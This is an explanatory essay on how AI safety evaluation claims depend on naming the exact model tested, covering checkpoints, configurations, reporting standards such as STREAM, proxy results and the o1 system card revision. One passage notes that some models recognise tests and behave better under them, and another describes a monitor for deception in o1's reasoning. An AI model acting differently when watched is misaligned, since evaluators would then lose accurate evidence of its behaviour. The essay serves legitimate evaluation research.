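# Which AI system a safety claim covers: naming and verifying the models behind evaluation results

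## What an evaluation result is a claim about

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something harmful, or tends to. Developers run these tests around a release and report them in a document called a *system card* (some call it a model card). Government institutes and outside auditors also run their own tests. Each test is run on one version of a model in one set-up, but the public claim is often about something broader, such as a named product or everything a developer offers.

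Suppose a testing team sends one saved version of a language model 200 harmful requests written in a simple cipher, to see whether the cipher gets around the model's training to refuse them. The model answers four. A month later, the developer states on its website, "Our models are safe against cipher attacks." The test covered one file of weights, with one set of instructions and one list of requests, in one week. The developer's claim covers more than one model, gives no date or numbers, and describes four answers out of 200 as "safe". The claim may still be true, but whether the test supports it depends on what exactly was tested, and there are at least five possibilities.

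### What can carry a safety property

The narrowest thing an evaluation result can be about is a *checkpoint*, the saved weights of a model (the numbers it learned) at one point in its training. Some properties belong to the weights fairly directly. For example, if the weights encode how to make a toxin, anyone who steals the file has that knowledge, whatever filters the developer's website applies.

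Testing a model's weights means running them in some *configuration*, which is everything around the weights that affects behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever operates the service), tools, reasoning effort (how long the model works before it answers), numerical precision, and the classifiers and other safeguards that screen inputs and outputs. In a test, the configuration also includes the *harness*, or scaffold, which is the software that runs the model on a task and gives it tools, memory and instructions. A *model instance* is one checkpoint in one configuration, as tested or served at a stated time. Identical copies running on different machines count as one instance.

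Researchers disagree about which details identify the tested system and which describe the conditions of the test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's "identity conditions" (name, version, whether it is fine-tuned) from its "operational context" (settings, tools, query limits, hardware). *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026) combines both in one object with eight components, including the hosting route, the precision and the harness. Under this definition, changing only the hosting route produces a different system, and a score for one does not transfer to the other.

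Their own data give some reason to prefer the wider boundary. Identical weights scored 26.12 at one hosting company and 62.25 at another on the same 128 office tasks. A later audit found that the first host rejected requests with more than four images, although the test needed thirteen, and that the second cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, although it advertised a limit eight times as high. Each host ran the tasks only once, and the tasks measure office work rather than safety, but a reader who knew only the model's name could not have told which score applied.

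Users mostly interact with a *deployed system*, meaning whatever they or the developer's staff actually reach. It may send different requests to different model instances. Testing one component can miss what happens in the whole system. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US standards agency, gives the example of an organisation that treats the security of its model as the security of its system and so leaves out the infrastructure. The effect of a configuration also doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a stress test in which the same scaffold raised one model's score to the top of a scale and left another's unchanged.

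Two kinds of group are broader than the deployed system. A *model family* consists of several model instances that a developer groups under one name or treats as versions of one model. A *fleet* is all the systems that a developer, or a stated group of developers, has in use at a given time, internally or publicly.

An invented product shows how one name can cover many of these. A developer launches Tern 2 in March and, in May, replaces its checkpoint with one trained to flatter users less, keeping the name. In the app, free users get the model at reduced precision and low reasoning effort, while paying users get full precision and high effort. A router sends any message that looks like chemistry to a set-up with stricter classifiers. Businesses reach the model through a programming interface and write their own system prompts. Staff do research with a version that does not refuse requests.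 By June, "Tern 2" has covered two checkpoints, at least five configurations and three deployed systems (the app, the programming interface and the staff tool). The developer's fleet also includes last year's Tern 1, which some customers still use, and the small Tern 2 Mini. If the cipher test took place in April, it was run on an instance that customers can no longer reach.

Real products behave like this. In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it markedly more flattering, then rolled the change back within four days, all under the same label. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, use the episode to split a claim about a named system into two assertions:

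1. Some configuration underwent evaluation and showed the property.
2. Later users who go by the same name, in the setting where the claim is meant to hold, reach that configuration.

A claim is called "bound" when its name for the system reliably identifies one configuration, and "unbound" when it does not. An unbound claim can be true of the system the testers evaluated, but nobody can tell afterwards which system that was.

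A dated version name only partly identifies the system behind an evaluation result. Over two months in 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent fixed requests to six OpenAI model names, four of them dated, and recorded the code that OpenAI returns to identify the serving set-up. The steadiest name, a dated one, returned 37 different codes in 11,600 responses. OpenAI does not document exactly what a new code means, so the figures are evidence that something in the serving set-up kept changing, but they do not show whether the model's behaviour changed too.

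### The parts of a complete claim

A claim that someone else could check has five parts: a subject, a property, the test conditions, a date and a quantity.

The subject of the claim is one of the carriers above, named in enough detail to identify it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to running evaluations, starts with the exact checkpoint revision and adds the chat template and the rendered prompt, because a change in the wrapper can be mistaken for a change in the model. Published practice is less specific. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that most providers name the systems they evaluated by family or variant.

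The property has to be something a test can settle, such as "answers at least ten of these 200 requests". "Safe" doesn't qualify until somebody defines what would count as safe. NIST's outline distinguishes testing, which determines a measurable characteristic by a specified, repeatable procedure, from evaluation, which is the broader judgement of whether something meets a set of criteria. The developer's sentence about cipher attacks is an evaluation in this sense, and the count of four is a test result.

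Test conditions include the configuration and how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't say how the testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the AAIMES Network of government evaluation bodies, asks evaluators to report the version, settings and prompts in enough detail that others can repeat the test or see how it relates to their own use. It lets evaluators withhold attack methods that would help a malicious reader.

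Test conditions matter most when a result is close to a limit. Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests in testing and the developer's ceiling is 5 per cent. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. If this model's compliance rate is more than three percentage points higher in ordinary use, the claim that it is below the ceiling is false, although the measurement was accurate. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) shows that, in general, a claim that a rate is below a threshold fails once the gap between test and deployment exceeds the margin by which the test result cleared the threshold. A claim that the behaviour exists remains true despite such a gap, provided that it is limited to the conditions in which the testers saw it.

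An evaluation claim includes a date because results expire. NIST's outline treats evaluation results in general as time-bound, and AI results as especially so, because both the systems and their surroundings change. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025) therefore has auditors list in advance which changes would make their evaluation obsolete. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) allows evaluators to reuse task definitions and scoring procedures across releases, but holds that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence once the build has changed materially. Frequent releases make retesting expensive, but the new evidence is still needed.

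### At least one, all, a rate, the best so far

Writers leave out quantity more easily than any other part of the claim, because ordinary English lets them write "our models resist the attack" without saying how many models. Suppose the Tern developer's fleet on 1 June consists of nine systems, and the property is answering ten or more of the 200 enciphered requests. The same finding can take four forms.

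| Quantity | The finding | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | At least one of the nine systems answers ten or more requests. | One system that does | A run on all nine in which none does |
| All | All nine systems answer ten or more. | A run on all nine in which each does | One system that answers fewer than ten |
| A stated rate | Three of the nine systems answer ten or more. | A run on all nine that gives a count of three | Four systems that do, or seven that do not |
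| The best so far | The most requests that any tester had got one of these systems to answer by 1 June is 24. | The record of that run, and a search of every earlier result that turns up nothing higher | One earlier result above 24 |

A rate needs particular care, because "12 per cent" might be a share of systems, of requests or of users. Partial checks are also most useful for rates, because testers who draw systems or requests at random can estimate a rate, with a margin of error, without examining everything. "The best so far" is a claim about a record. A result of 60 in July would leave the June claim true but useless, and the record doesn't cover systems that nobody has tried.

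The other two forms are known in logic as existential and universal claims. An *existential claim* is that at least one system in a group has a property, and a system that makes the claim true is called a *witness*. One witness is enough to confirm the claim, but refuting it requires examining the whole group, because any unexamined system might be a witness. A *universal claim* is that every system in the group has the property. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it requires examining every system.

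To deny that at least one system answers the requests is to assert that every system fails to answer them. So "our models are safe against cipher attacks" is a universal claim even though it doesn't contain the word "all", and it is false if even one of those models answers the requests.

The philosopher Karl Popper made this asymmetry famous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates it with unicorns and swans. No failed search proves that unicorns do not exist, and no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, though one black swan proves that they are not. In these examples, there is always another place to look. A fleet is finite, so someone who tests all nine systems can settle either kind of claim about the scores.

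That requires a complete list of the nine, fixed at a given date, and a way to confirm that the systems under test are the ones on it. A developer that wants to keep the list private could publish a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a model or a list without revealing it. *Attestation*, signed evidence from hardware about which software or weights a machine is running, could then link a live service to an entry on the list.

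### When a test finds nothing

All this applies to a score on a fixed set of requests, which one run per system more or less settles. The claim "safe against cipher attacks" is broader because it covers every cipher, every request and every amount of persistence, as well as every system. There are few enough systems to check one by one, but too many possible inputs.

Dijkstra described the same difficulty for computer programs in *Structured programming*, a working paper of August 1969. Testing can reveal bugs but can never show that a program has none, because the possible inputs vastly outnumber any sample. He concluded that confidence in a program should come from proof based on its text. NIST's outline notes that formal verification of large AI models is not generally achievable, so evaluators mostly have to rely on sampling.

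An AI model may also fail a task it is capable of because the testers set up the test badly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of a class of software flaws called buffer overflows. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5 per cent figure accurately reported the first test but understated what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a success sets a lower bound on capability but a failure does not set an upper bound. They accept in principle that, for misuse, testers may learn something from a failure if they are better at drawing out dangerous behaviour than any likely attacker, but they think current evaluations do not meet this condition. *The 2026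 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still holds that tests in general cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

One transcript in which Tern 2 answers an enciphered request shows only that one instance did so once. We would need more evidence to know how often Tern 2 does this and whether Tern 2 Mini would do the same.

### Four views on naming the subject

How precisely, then, does a published result have to name its subject?

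- Every result must name the version tested, a view that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, turns into a requirement to specify which tested instances were identical to the deployed model.
- One result can stand for a model family, so that a test on one instance serves as a *proxy result*, a result used as evidence about another.
- Evaluators can publish findings without naming the systems, because an existential claim is true whichever system is the witness.
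- Auditors and regulators should assess the developer rather than the model, since a developer's safety practices can outlast any single version.

The views differ on how much systems with the same name vary, what anyone can verify without a name, and what the law counts as the same model.

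## The view that every result must name the version tested

The main argument for naming the version tested in every result is that other people can't reliably repeat a result or compare it with another unless they know which system it came from. The evaluators also need to know this to correct or withdraw the result reliably.

Suppose the developer of Tern 2 discovers in July that the May checkpoint's training data included the 200 enciphered requests from the cipher test. That checkpoint may have refused the requests only because it had seen them before, so its results are unreliable, while the March checkpoint's results are still valid. If every published result names its checkpoint, the evaluators know which results to withdraw. If the results are labeled only "Tern 2", readers have to discard all of them or keep some unreliable ones.

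*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) compares version names to the lot numbers that clinical studies must report for drugs. It asks journals to require a full version string, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of "GPT-4o". The full string is better because the model behind the shorter name can change. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) explains that a programmer can usually request a model by a fixed snapshot name or by an alias, which the provider may later point at a newer model. Someone who uses the alias may get different weights, prompts and safety filters without notice. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts three dated versions of GPT-4o and warns researchers not to assume that a new version behaves much like the old one.

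Software engineering research suggests that naming the version solves only part of the problem. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) examined 85 articles. Eight identified the model only by a generic phrase such as "ChatGPT", and ten did not specify the minor version in their published code. Missing or incomplete code and data were a bigger obstacle, ruling out 50 of the 85 articles. Only five studies were fit to try to reproduce, and none could be fully reproduced. Another major cause of failure was that old models had been retired, which naming the version does not fix.

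### Laboratory reports and security certificates

Other industries have long required this kind of identification. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, a test report must identify the tested item unambiguously and state that the results relate only to the items tested. If a laboratory crushes one bicycle helmet, its report covers only that helmet, and a manufacturer making a claim about the whole production line needs further evidence that the other helmets are the same.

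Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, each certificate names a particular version of a product as its "target of evaluation". A certificate for version 4.1 of a firewall does not in itself cover version 4.2, even if the vendor changed very little.

Most AI evaluators can't identify what they are testing as directly as these schemes allow. The laboratory has the helmet itself, and a firewall customer can usually look up which version is installed. The weights of a commercial language model normally stay on the developer's servers, so an outside evaluator sends requests to a model name without seeing which weights respond.

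### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* contains the most developed version of the rule for AI safety tests. Eight researchers published it in August 2025 after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A system card earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only the minimum, and nothing otherwise. Developers get no credit for information published outside the system card.

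Criterion 3(i) covers the version tested and has four parts, A to D. Parts A and B are the minimum, and full credit also requires C and D. For example, suppose the developer of Tern 2 tests it on 150 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. The system card contains one sentence on the result: "Tern 2 scored 12 per cent, well below the expert score of 40 per cent."

That sentence is based on two tests. On 3 February, the developer tested an early checkpoint that had no refusal training, with the classifiers switched off. It answered 57 of the 150 questions correctly (38 per cent). On 20 February, the developer tested a later checkpoint with all the safeguards planned for launch. That checkpoint refused most of the questions and answered 18 correctly (12 per cent). Training then continued, and the developer released a third checkpoint on 10 March without running the virology test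 on it.

The original sentence fails all four parts. The right-hand column below shows what the developer could have written instead.

| Part | What the system card must do | A passage that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| A | Specify which tested instances were identical to the deployed model, or make clear that none was | "We tested two instances, Tern 2-early and Tern 2-late. Neither is identical to the model released on 10 March." |
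| B | If the test included instances other than the deployed model, specify which had the full set of safeguards and which had fewer | "Tern 2-early had no refusal training or classifiers. Tern 2-late had every safeguard used at launch." |
| C | If the test did not include the deployed model, estimate how its capability differs from that of at least one tested instance | "On a public biology benchmark, the released model scored four percentage points higher than Tern 2-early." |
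| D | Label the instances in each test clearly and consistently with the descriptions above | "Virology troubleshooting: Tern 2-early, 38 per cent; Tern 2-late, 12 per cent." |

The revised passage changes what a reader would conclude. The original sentence suggests that Tern 2 knows little virology. The new one shows that a version without safeguards came within two points of the experts, and that the released model is probably somewhat more capable. Anyone who gets round the safeguards might therefore have expert-level help. (The four-point difference is on another benchmark, so it doesn't translate directly into a virology score.)

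This is why STREAM recommends testing both with and without safeguards. A test without them approximates what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing them. But removing safeguards can damage a model, and in two tests in OpenAI's o1 system card, the version with safeguards scored higher.

STREAM requires less than the phrase "exact model version" in its summary checklist suggests. A developer can satisfy part A by calling an instance the "launch candidate", without giving an identifier that anyone outside the company could use. The criterion connects the test to the release, which is what a reader of a system card most needs on launch day, but it doesn't require a date or a snapshot name. The accompanying example is better because it gives a timestamp for each instance of a fictional model, Apex 2.7. However, one date has the day first and another has the month first, so a reader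 cannot be sure whether "1/11/2024" is in January or November.

STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a system card can get full marks even if the model is dangerous or the test is badly designed, as long as the card includes enough information for a reader to notice the problem.

### What other guidance asks for

Several documents from 2026 ask evaluators to identify the system they tested, but they emphasise different details. *Evaluation Cards* is a public database and reporting format from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who work on evaluation practice. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) call it a permissive standard because a card with some fields blank still counts. They chose this approach because forms that evaluators must fill in by hand have not been widely adopted.

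*Evaluation Cards* also has to reconcile the different names that sources use for the same model, a problem that a single system card doesn't have. The software treats "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one name and maps such variants to stable identifiers. Without this step, results for one model would be scattered across several records. But "gpt-4-0613" is a dated snapshot and "gpt-4" is not, so grouping them can present results for two checkpoints as if they were for one, which is the mistake that naming the version should prevent.

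Governments have also produced guidance. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. *Best Practice* asks for more detail than the other documents about how the evaluator accessed the model, because the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers, as in the hosting comparison described earlier.

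Canada's contribution to the AAIMES Network's series of posts (the same network, abbreviated) is shorter and covers evaluations of every kind. The things it lists to withhold include dangerous datasets, attack methods and test questions that might leak into training data, but not the model's identity.

| | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | *Evaluation Cards*, with EvalEval's user guide | *Best Practice* | Canadian post for the AAIMES Network |
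|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | A consistent label for each instance | Model name and developer | Not listed separately from version | Which model or system |
| Version | Which instances match the deployed model | System ID | Model version | Version |
| Date | Appears only in the example | Model's release date | Not a listed requirement | Asked of the dataset, not the model |
| Settings | Prompts, sampling, tools and harness | Prompts, sampling settings, harness version and random seeds | Prompts, reasoning effort, scoring set-up and version of the test code | Temperature, prompts and anything else that could change the result |
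| Safeguards | Which were active, and for which instance | Not named in the set-up list | On or off, with the reason | Not named separately |
| Access route | Not part of the version criterion | Not named in the set-up list | Provider and known serving details | Not named separately |

The date gets little attention in this guidance. Academic researchers take it more seriously. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of mistakes in security research with language models, lists the access date as one way to specify a snapshot, alongside the endpoint version and the commit ID (the code that marks one saved state of a file). A date is especially useful when the provider offers only an alias, because later readers can at least use it to judge when they should not expect the same behaviour.

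A bigger gap is in which tests the two documents cover. STREAM applies only to benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. *Best Practice* excludes agent evaluations, tests of safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. Both would leave out the Tern cipher test and many of the tests behind public claims that a model is safe. STREAM does say that its criteria would extend easily to areas such as cybersecurity.

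None of this guidance is compulsory. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes another document, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft for voluntary adoption, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The international network took its three design principles from that draft: comparability, realism and control of costs. ISO/IEC 17025 does bind a laboratory that wants accreditation under it, and a vendor can't get a Common Criteria certificate without a named target. An AI developer that ignores STREAM loses nothing except a good score. (Legal duties to identify models are a separate matter.)

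### What developers report in practice

The only published scoring of system cards against STREAM covers three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, and all three then settled the disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

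Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, and eight were met in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing fully how testers drew out the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The reports met far fewer criteria for any single test. Gemini's met at most 5 of the 19 that applied, and Claude's met at most 11 of 23. Reed and colleagues do not single out naming the version as a gap.

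The industry as a whole would probably score lower than these figures, since the three companies were already among the most open about such tests. But all three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have used it as a checklist. All three scorers had also helped write the standard.

One of their examples shows why a correct model name isn't enough for a fair comparison. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, which suggested no progress. The test's designers later ran both models on a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer rather than just one. On that version o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent, a difference the easier format had hidden.

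The August 2026 audit in *Silent Updates* is the best evidence on version names. It found that only Anthropic even partly met the requirement to name the snapshot it evaluated. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, and the company has documented fixed identifiers for its models since the Claude 4.6 generation. OpenAI's GPT-5 card uses labels such as "gpt-5-thinking", which covered a changing series of deployments, and Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro names the model family.

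Reporting of settings is worse. Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model and measurement. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported one, the outside parties gave 16.6 per cent of the basic settings and the developers gave none. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the checkpoint, the configuration or a mistake.

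*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and found that most providers scored below 60 per cent. This is weaker evidence for the present question because an automated system did the scoring and the framework covers documentation as a whole.

### The cost of retesting

Developers release models often, and running a full set of safety tests on each one takes time and money. One objection is that if every result applies only to the version tested, developers must either retest constantly or have no safety results for the system people are using.

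Naming a version, however, takes much less work than retesting it. The developer already knows which checkpoint it used, and STREAM's own sample answers address many criteria in only a few sentences. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) tells reviewers to treat a missing version as a minor revision, which suggests that the omission is easy to fix. STREAM also doesn't require a test of the final model. In the Tern example, the developer earns full credit without running the virology test on the March release, because it admits this and estimates the difference.

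That concession makes the rule practical to follow, but it also makes part C easy to satisfy. STREAM acknowledges that there is no established method for estimating the difference in capability, and it accepts a brief qualitative description. A developer could write "we expect the released model to perform similarly" and receive the same credit as one that ran both models on a demanding benchmark. I think a future version of the standard should score these differently, perhaps by reserving full credit for a measured comparison and giving half to an opinion.

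Outside evaluators have tighter budgets than developers, and *Best Practice* doesn't specify which of its recommendations they should drop when they can't afford all of them. Recording the model version, provider and date should be among the last they drop, because it costs almost nothing and nobody can reliably reconstruct these details later.

### Frequent updates

A precisely named model may also no longer be available. On 17 August 2026, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) checked the fifteen models named in its own study and found that ten could no longer be queried. Someone who wants to repeat the tests on those ten can't, even though they know exactly which models were used.

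With open weights, a researcher can keep a copy of the model and run it years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* recommends that researchers record where and when they downloaded the model and, if resources allow, store a copy. *Chasing Shadows* points out that owners also update open models on public platforms, so the same name can lead to different files.

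A closed model's version name still has some use after the model is retired. It lets evaluators correct or withdraw an old result without rerunning it, as with the contaminated May checkpoint. It also helps readers avoid applying an old description to a newer model. Tern 2's March system card might truthfully describe an instance as "identical to the deployed model", but after the May update that would be false of the model customers reach. A reader would need the snapshot name to notice the change. STREAM grades a document at one point in time and has no rule for marking a result as out of date.

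Because models are updated, evaluators must also decide how specific the name should be. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded serving codes that kept changing even when the model's dated name stayed the same, and evaluators cannot write a new report for every change. A sensible minimum would be to report the most specific identifier the provider offers, along with the date, the main settings and the safeguards. Readers would still miss some changes to the serving set-up, but they could tell that a checkpoint had been replaced whenever the provider gave the new one a new identifier.

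### Labels that outsiders cannot check

Suppose a developer reports that it tested "tern-2-2026-03-10", and a customer who requests that version gets a reply with the same label. The developer's own software wrote both labels. *Silent Updates* found no public way for an outsider to confirm that the weights, system prompt and classifiers now in service match the ones in the evaluation. The audit therefore treats naming a snapshot as necessary but not sufficient.

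This is the most serious of the three objections because it means a result can name its version and still mislead, while the other two concern cost and convenience. There are partial remedies. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to run a few questions first, compare the scores with published ones and investigate any large discrepancy. That can expose a badly configured or degraded model, but it would miss a small change or one that affects only rare requests. STREAM lets a developer withhold sensitive details if an independent party, such as a government institute, has seen them and vouches for them in the system card. Under the same arrangement, someone with internal access could confirm which checkpoint the developer tested. Cryptographic labels could go further, but providers would have to adopt them.

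A version label commits the developer to a specific claim, even if nobody has checked it. If Anthropic had tested an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.7 than the one it released, an employee or an auditor with access to its records could show that the statement in the system card was false. If a developer had written only that "our models" passed, it would be much harder to show that it had misreported its testing.

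## The view that one result can stand for a model family

Developers test a model while they are still training it, so their system cards often contain proxy results, which come from versions slightly older than the one they release. Developers argue that the last few weeks of training mostly affect how a model formats its answers and follows instructions, and that such changes rarely enable a model to help with a biological weapon if it couldn't before. If they are right, a test on a nearby version is good evidence about the released model, and rerunning every test would add little.

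Developers also have a practical reason to test earlier versions, because red teamers, the people they invite to attack a model, need weeks to do their work. OpenAI (2024) gave red teamers a series of snapshots of its reasoning model o1 from October to early December, and released the model on 5 December. If the red teamers had waited for the final checkpoint, OpenAI would have had to delay the release or publish without their findings. STREAM gives full credit to a developer that didn't test the final version, as long as it says so and estimates the difference. EU guidance generally treats a model's later versions as part of one lifecycle.

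### The steps of the inference

Suppose the developer of Tern 2 tests its 20 February checkpoint on a set of hacking challenges. The checkpoint solves 20 per cent of them, and the developer considers a model dangerous if it solves 50 per cent. On 10 March the developer releases a later checkpoint without repeating the test. The argument that the released model is below the 50 per cent threshold has four steps, each needing its own evidence.

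| Step | What the developer says | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tested instance | "The 20 February checkpoint solved 20 per cent." | A record of the checkpoint, its configuration and its safeguards, and of how hard the testers tried |
| The stated difference | "Since then we have trained it to follow instructions better." | A complete list of changes to the weights, tools, reasoning effort and safeguards |
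| The reason the difference does not matter | "Following instructions better adds little to hacking skill." | Scores for both versions on a related test, or past cases in which similar training had little effect |
| The conclusion about the released instance | "The released model would solve fewer than 50 per cent." | A gap between the score and the danger line that is larger than any plausible gain |

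The conclusion is a matter of arithmetic. If *s* is the tested score, *d* is the largest gain that the changes could plausibly have produced, and *T* is the danger line, the developer needs *s* + *d* to be less than *T*. With a score of 20 and a line of 50, the conclusion holds for any gain under 30 points, so a rough estimate of *d* will do. With a score of 47, the developer would need to know *d* to within three points, and it would be easier to run the test again. (If the testers failed to draw out everything the February checkpoint could do, that shortfall has to fit inside the gap as well.)

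Whether a result from one model version can stand in for another depends on how similar the versions are and how far the score is from the threshold. A fairly different version can be good enough when the score is far from the threshold, but even a very similar one can be inadequate when the score is close to it.

### The o1 system card

The best-known dispute about proxy results concerns the card that OpenAI published with o1 on 5 December 2024. OpenAI wrote that its evaluations pertained to "the full family of o1 models" and that exact numbers for the model in use might vary slightly. The card had no list of checkpoints. In the section on its tests for catastrophic risks, which it calls Preparedness evaluations, OpenAI wrote that it had used a "near-final" model. It mentioned "an earlier checkpoint" in the passage on METR, a nonprofit that tests whether models could pose catastrophic risks.

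OpenAI's o1 solved 13 per cent of university-level hacking challenges, while o1-preview, the version released in September, solved 25 per cent. On the day o1 was released, the commentator Dylan Patel pointed out that it did worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks. He suspected that OpenAI had cut the model's precision too far or reduced its thinking time to make it more usable. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that some of the benchmarks had not been run on the release version, which should be better than the tested checkpoint. He said that the Preparedness tests were meant more to certify that a model isn't dangerous than to measure exactly what it can do.

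The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these exchanges and, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, objected that OpenAI had checked a weaker model for dangerous capabilities, labelled the results "o1" and released a stronger one. OpenAI's card described the Preparedness results as a lower bound on the risk, but he argued that deciding whether a model is safe requires an upper bound. He had asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released model, and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December.

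Zvi was right to object to the Preparedness tests, but he went too far. He wrote that the system card contained no proper data on the released o1 apart from the outside testers' reports, and he presumed that METR had tested the final version. METR replied that it had also tested an earlier checkpoint, as the card had said.

OpenAI settled most of this on 19 December, when it added a section on the scope of testing. In the revised card, OpenAI (2024) named two checkpoints and assigned the tests to them:

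| Tests | Description in the card of 5 December | Checkpoint named on 19 December |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, jailbreaks and other safety evaluations | "o1" | o1-dec5-release |
| Preparedness evaluations | A near-final model | o1-near-final-checkpoint |
| External red teaming | Various snapshots, October to early December | o1-near-final-checkpoint |

The refusal and jailbreak scores, which Zvi thought came from another model, did apply to the release. He had read the card closely enough to write a long review, yet he still assigned several results to the wrong version. OpenAI knew which checkpoint it had used for each test, and publishing a three-line list of them on 5 December would have prevented both his mistake and Patel's.

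OpenAI added the list two weeks after publishing the card and two days after launching an improved o1 on 17 December. In a footnote, it limited the card to the two listed checkpoints and excluded the 17 December model and any later update. But it kept the sentence about the full family of o1 models, so the revised card makes a claim about a family while excluding that family's newest member. The date at the top of the page is still 5 December, and only another footnote shows when the new section appeared. The list probably also simplifies the testing, since it puts several months of red teaming on "various snapshots" under a single checkpoint.

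### How good the o1 inference was

The revised card at least lets a reader follow OpenAI's reasoning through the four steps. OpenAI tested the near-final checkpoint. It said the later version was better at following formats and instructions, after "incremental" training on the same base model. It gave little support for the claim that this difference does not matter. It wrote only that it had determined that the earlier results still applied, and it gave no comparison of the two checkpoints.

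The original card contains evidence against this view. OpenAI attributed o1's poor showing on the hacking challenges largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that is correct, instruction-following could account for most of a twelve-point gap on the university-level challenges. Yet OpenAI improved instruction-following, among other skills, between the near-final checkpoint and the release, and treated the change as too small to affect the results.

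Even so, the conclusion may well have been right. OpenAI had rated o1-preview as a low cybersecurity risk with a score of 25 per cent, so the released o1 would have had to score considerably higher to change the rating. We can't tell how much higher, because the card doesn't give the threshold for medium risk. The set had just over a hundred challenges, and running them again on the release version would have measured its actual score.

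Two other proxy results in the same card attracted less attention. OpenAI built a monitor to look for deception in the model's reasoning and ran it on responses to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. The responses came from o1-preview, but OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged 0.17 per cent of "o1's responses". That wording is defensible if "o1" means the family, but most readers would take it as a finding about the model released that day.

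OpenAI also reused earlier tests of the component that summarises the model's reasoning for users. The case for reuse is stronger here because the summariser had not changed. But the reasoning it summarised came from a new model, so applying the earlier results still required some justification.

### A card that says which checkpoint

OpenAI did better eight weeks later in its card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. Near the start, the card listed a near-final checkpoint and the launched one (OpenAI, 2025). The red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used the near-final checkpoint, and all other evaluations used the launched one. The name "o3-mini" meant the launched checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

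From 4 January, OpenAI let members of the public try to break the near-final checkpoint in an online contest. On average, 3.6 per cent of a user's attacks succeeded, compared with 1.9 per cent for o1. The card again states that the contest used the near-final checkpoint, so readers know that the 3.6 per cent figure is for a version that customers never had.

OpenAI's reason for carrying these results over was no better than before. It wrote that it had determined that its risk recommendations "remain valid", but again published no comparison. Sceptical readers can still tell which results to doubt and rely on the rest. The o1 card's first readers couldn't separate the results this way, and Zvi ended up distrusting nearly all of it.

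*Silent Updates* found that other developers differ in how precisely they identify the model they tested. Anthropic says its results for Claude Opus 4.7 came from the final snapshot, so at launch there was no need to argue that results from one version applied to another. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro names only the family, so readers don't know which version the results came from and can't judge whether they apply to another.

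### The same weights with more computing power

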